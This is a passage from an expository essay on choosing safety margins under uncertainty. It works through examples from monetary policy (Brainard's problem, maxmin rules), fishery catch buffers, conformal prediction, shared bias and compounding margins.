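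Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, also found in a fuller model of the economy that uncertainty about the persistence of inflation can justify a stronger response, while uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens it. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the result back to a 1979 paper by Craine. Both examples use ordinary averages, so the reversal doesn't depend on worst-case reasoning.

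Worst-case reasoning can make the bank's response larger. If the unknown factor could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst case is always 1.5, and a maxmin bank would remove 6.9 points instead of 5. Giannoni (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, using a model in which households and firms anticipate the bank's policy. The bank dislikes swings in inflation, output and the interest rate. It knows only ranges for how strongly spending responds to interest rates and how quickly prices adjust. In the worst case, shocks have especially large effects on inflation and output, so the bank accepts larger swings in the interest rate to limit those effects.

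Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favor action, though. In Brainard's problem, suppose b could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A maxmin bank then applies the full 10 units, which makes the worst overshoot equal to the worst shortfall. If b could be as low as 0.1, the bank applies 12.5 units, because the worst shortfall from applying 10 would now be larger than the worst overshoot. Onatski and Stock similarly found that a bank should respond more aggressively if its policy might have almost no effect. But if b could be even slightly negative, the bank should do nothing, because any action could widen the gap. A tiny change in the lowest possible b can therefore move the bank from doing more than the as-if rule recommends to doing nothing.

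Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, argues that concern about worst cases doesn't always make policy more aggressive. Among studies that look for one rule to suit several models, the robust rule in Pearlman (2019) responds more aggressively than the rules designed for single models, while SUERF's *Monetary policy rules model uncertainty meets design limits* recommends extra restraint. The two studies use different models and goals, so neither gives a general direction for caution. To find the safe side, a decision-maker has to compare how her uncertainty affects the result if she acts with how it affects the result if she holds back.

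### A chosen chance of going over

For a fishery the safe direction is usually clear, since a smaller catch leaves more fish. Fisheries managers can set the size of the margin by combining the spread between past assessments of a stock with a chance of overfishing that they are willing to accept. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the rule is

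catch = estimated limit × e^(σ × z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors on the logarithmic scale, and z is the point on the standard bell curve that matches the accepted chance. The buffers for a σ of 0.36 are as follows.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | z | Cut in the catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 45% | −0.13 | 4% |
| 40% | −0.25 | 9% |
| 10% | −1.28 | 37% |
| 5% | −1.64 | 45% |

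The rule requires managers to state how much risk they accept, which a flat discount doesn't. Under the percentile rule for unequal losses, a 40% chance of exceeding the limit is right if each tonne over it causes 1.5 times as much loss as each tonne under it. A manager who fears that the stock will collapse should accept a much smaller chance.

The spread between assessments does not reflect any error they share. Suppose every assessment puts the limit 20% too high, perhaps because they all overestimate how many fish die of natural causes, which makes the stock look more productive than it is. This shared error does not change the spread, so σ stays at 0.36, but a 9% cut now leaves a 60% chance of overfishing instead of 40%.

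### Models that the data cannot rule out

Someone who uses a worst-case rule needs to decide which models to include. Hansen and Sargent use statistics to limit the choice. One way, called detection-error calibration, is to include only models that would be hard to distinguish from the favored one using the available data.

Suppose the buyer knows the true values of n similar assets, which have a standard deviation of 20. Her favored model puts their mean at 100, and a rival puts it d points lower. If she picks whichever model makes the data more probable, her chance of picking the wrong one is the same whichever is true:

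chance of error = Φ(−d × √n / 40)

If she takes seriously any rival model that she would confuse with her own at least 10% of the time, d can be as large as 51.3/√n. With records of 25 assets, she allows for a mean about 10 points lower, so she needs an estimate of about 110 at a price of 100. With records of 100 assets, she needs about 105.

The same test can set λ, the penalty in the multiplier rule. In the earlier example with means of 10 and 12, she preferred the safer option when λ was below 8. She could choose λ so that the opponent's distortion of the riskier option would fool her 10% of the time. λ is then below 8 if she has fewer than 12 past payoffs from that option and above 8 if she has more. A few more observations can therefore change her decision. The 10% is still a convention, but it is easier to discuss than a value of λ.

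This method keeps rare disasters under consideration. If one asset in 1,000 becomes worthless, a buyer with 100 records has a 90% chance of having seen no such loss, so her data are only weak evidence against that possibility. But old data can rule out a model that is about to become true, as Graham's long record would have done in 1954.

In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) study programs that learn from a record of past decisions and forecast how well a new policy will do. The forecast is the worst result among all models within a fixed distance of the data. As the record grows, the chance that the true result is worse than the forecast falls exponentially, and it falls more slowly with any less cautious method.

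In the buyer's case, a distance of 0.01 in relative entropy lowers the estimated mean by 2.8 points however many records she has. The chance that the lowered mean is still too high is about 8% with 100 records and about 4 in a million with 1,000. Detection-error calibration instead keeps the error rate at 10% and shrinks the margin as she collects more records. A buyer who already has plenty of protection might prefer to use new data to reduce her margin.

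### Margins from errors on past cases

Conformal methods set the margin from the errors a model made on held-out cases, which were not used to build it. Suppose the buyer has 99 held-out appraisals and now knows what those assets were worth. She sorts the errors from the lowest (the worst underestimate) to the highest (the worst overestimate) and uses the 90th as her margin. If the new asset resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than her margin.

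The argument holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve and the model is poor, though a poor model makes large errors and so leads to a large margin. For a 95% guarantee she needs at least 19 records, and with exactly 19 her margin is the largest error she has seen.

With many records in the running example, the 90% margin is about 26 points. But the guarantee is an average over all assets, and she buys only the ones that look best, so the optimizer's curse applies again. If she buys whenever the estimate minus 26 is above 100, the reduced estimate is still too high for about 36% of her purchases, instead of 10%.

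Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, avoid this problem by calibrating a whole set of options at once. For each past case, they find the smallest margin that would have removed every unsafe option. They take a high percentile of these margins and apply it to the new case. With n past cases and a target of 90%, the chance that every remaining option is safe is at least 90%, and at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1) if no two past margins are equal. The decision-maker can choose any remaining option without weakening the guarantee.

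Suppose the buyer sees ten assets at a time, each priced at 100, and wants a 90% chance that every asset passing her test is worth its price. An older approach would set the margin to cover the errors in all ten estimates, which takes about 46 points. The method of Bao and colleagues needs only about 30, because an overestimate does no harm if the asset is still worth its price or fails the test. Graham's 50 points would let through an asset worth less than its price in fewer than 1% of such groups.

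In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) show that, under certain conditions, the value lost by raising reliability slightly equals the decision's sensitivity to errors divided by how common errors of that size are. Large errors are rare, so the last few points of reliability sacrifice a lot of value. With the buyer's errors, going from 90% to 91% reliability adds about 1.2 points to the margin for one asset, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 5.5.

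All these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the buyer's estimates become 20 points too high after she sets her margin, the 30-point margin works like one of 10 points. The chance that every asset she accepts from a group of ten is worth its price drops from 90% to about 51%. With more records from before the change, she would only estimate the wrong margin more precisely. She needs recent cases, or an additional allowance for change that she can't calculate from her past errors.

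### When more is at stake

All the methods so far require someone to choose a level of protection, such as 90%. Brian Hill's theory of confidence ties that choice to the stakes. A decision-maker has several nested sets of models. She is only fairly confident that the truth is in the smallest set, and more confident that it is in the wider ones. The more important the decision, the more confidence she demands, so she applies the worst-case rule to a wider set.

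Suppose the buyer is fairly confident that assets like this average between 95 and 105, and almost sure that they average between 70 and 130. For a small purchase at a price of 100, she might use the narrow range and require an estimate of 105. If she were investing her life savings, she might use the wide range and require 130. Her evidence is the same in both cases, but she needs more confidence when a mistake would cost more. On this theory, someone might reasonably use a margin for a house and none for a lamp.

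She still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires and what counts as one decision. If she splits a large investment into a hundred small purchases and judges each by the narrow range, she has the same exposure with almost no margin. This is especially dangerous when one error affects every asset at once, so she should measure the stakes by everything that depends on the same assumption.

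### What more data cannot remove

Averaging many appraisals reduces noise, but it leaves any bias they share. Ghoroghi, Rezgui and Ghaemi (2026), in *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation*, work out what this means for someone who must decide whether a change has been an improvement. Suppose the model's bias could be anything from −B to B, and the measured improvement also has normal noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n. To keep the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement at 5% or less, the measured improvement must exceed

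B + 1.645 × σ / √n

Suppose the buyer averages n independent appraisals of one asset. Each has noise of 20 points, and all share an unknown bias of up to 10 points. Ignoring her prior, she needs the average to exceed the price by the following margins.

| Number of appraisals | Allowance for bias | Allowance for noise | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32.9 | 42.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
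| 25 | 10 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 |

She should therefore reduce her margin as she gathers appraisals, but not below 10.

Bias also limits which bargains she can recognize. Suppose one asset is worth exactly its price and its appraisals are 10 points too high, while another is worth 20 more than its price and its appraisals are 10 points too low. In both cases the appraisals average 10 above the price, so she cannot tell the two apart, however many appraisals she gets. Ghoroghi and colleagues prove that, in general, no test can reliably detect an improvement of 2B or less while controlling the rate of false alarms. Improvements just above this limit can be detected, but only with many appraisals. To have an 80% chance of recognizing a bargain, she needs about 25 appraisals if it is worth 30 more than its price, 99 if it is worth 25 more, and almost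 2,500 if it is worth 21 more.

This is a worst-case result. If she knew that the appraisals were always 10 points too high, she could subtract 10 and need no further allowance. If she only wanted the highest average profit and thought the bias equally likely to be positive or negative, she would have no reason to add 10 either. The result is relevant to someone who must limit the chance of a mistake whatever the bias is.

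She also has to find B, and past errors don't determine it. Ghoroghi and colleagues warn that the largest error in a sample of checks is not a proven upper limit, because the model may be less accurate in conditions nobody checked. A second appraisal method with different weaknesses may therefore help more than another hundred appraisals of the same kind.

### Margins on top of margins

When people add a margin to each uncertain number in a calculation, the combined margin can be larger than they intended. Suppose a planner multiplies three independent factors that follow lognormal distributions with the same spread, using the 95th percentile of each. On a logarithmic scale, the three margins add up to 3 × 1.645 = 4.93 standard deviations of a single factor. But high and low values partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3, or 1.73, times that of a single factor. Her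 result is therefore 4.93/1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, or at about the 99.8th percentile, so its chance of being too low is about 0.2% instead of the 5% she intended.

With ten factors, the chance falls to about one in 10 million. To reach the 95th percentile of a product of three factors, she should set each factor at about its 83rd percentile.

Multiplying separate margins can make the total much too large. Suppose that, as in toxicology, each margin is a factor of 10, and that each 10 is the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. Multiplying three of them gives 1,000, but if the factors are independent, the 95th percentile of their product is only about 54. The full 1,000 is right only if the factors always rise and fall together. If the decision-maker doesn't know how closely they are related, the right margin is somewhere between 54 and 1,000,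 and finding out may be more useful than refining any single factor.

Margins can compound in an organization without anyone noticing. If a sales team adds 20% to its forecast, a warehouse manager adds 20% to that, and a purchasing manager adds 20% more, the company orders 73% more than the original forecast. Each may think theirs is the only margin. They could avoid this by passing on their best estimates and the likely size of the errors, so that whoever places the order can add a single margin that covers all the errors.

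Applying one margin at the end also avoids having to decide which value of each input is cautious. In Brainard's problem, no value for the strength of the policy is. A bank that assumes its policy is strong will do less and risk leaving the gap open, while one that assumes it is weak will do more and risk overshooting. The bank found its best action of 8 by keeping the whole range of effects in the calculation until it chose.
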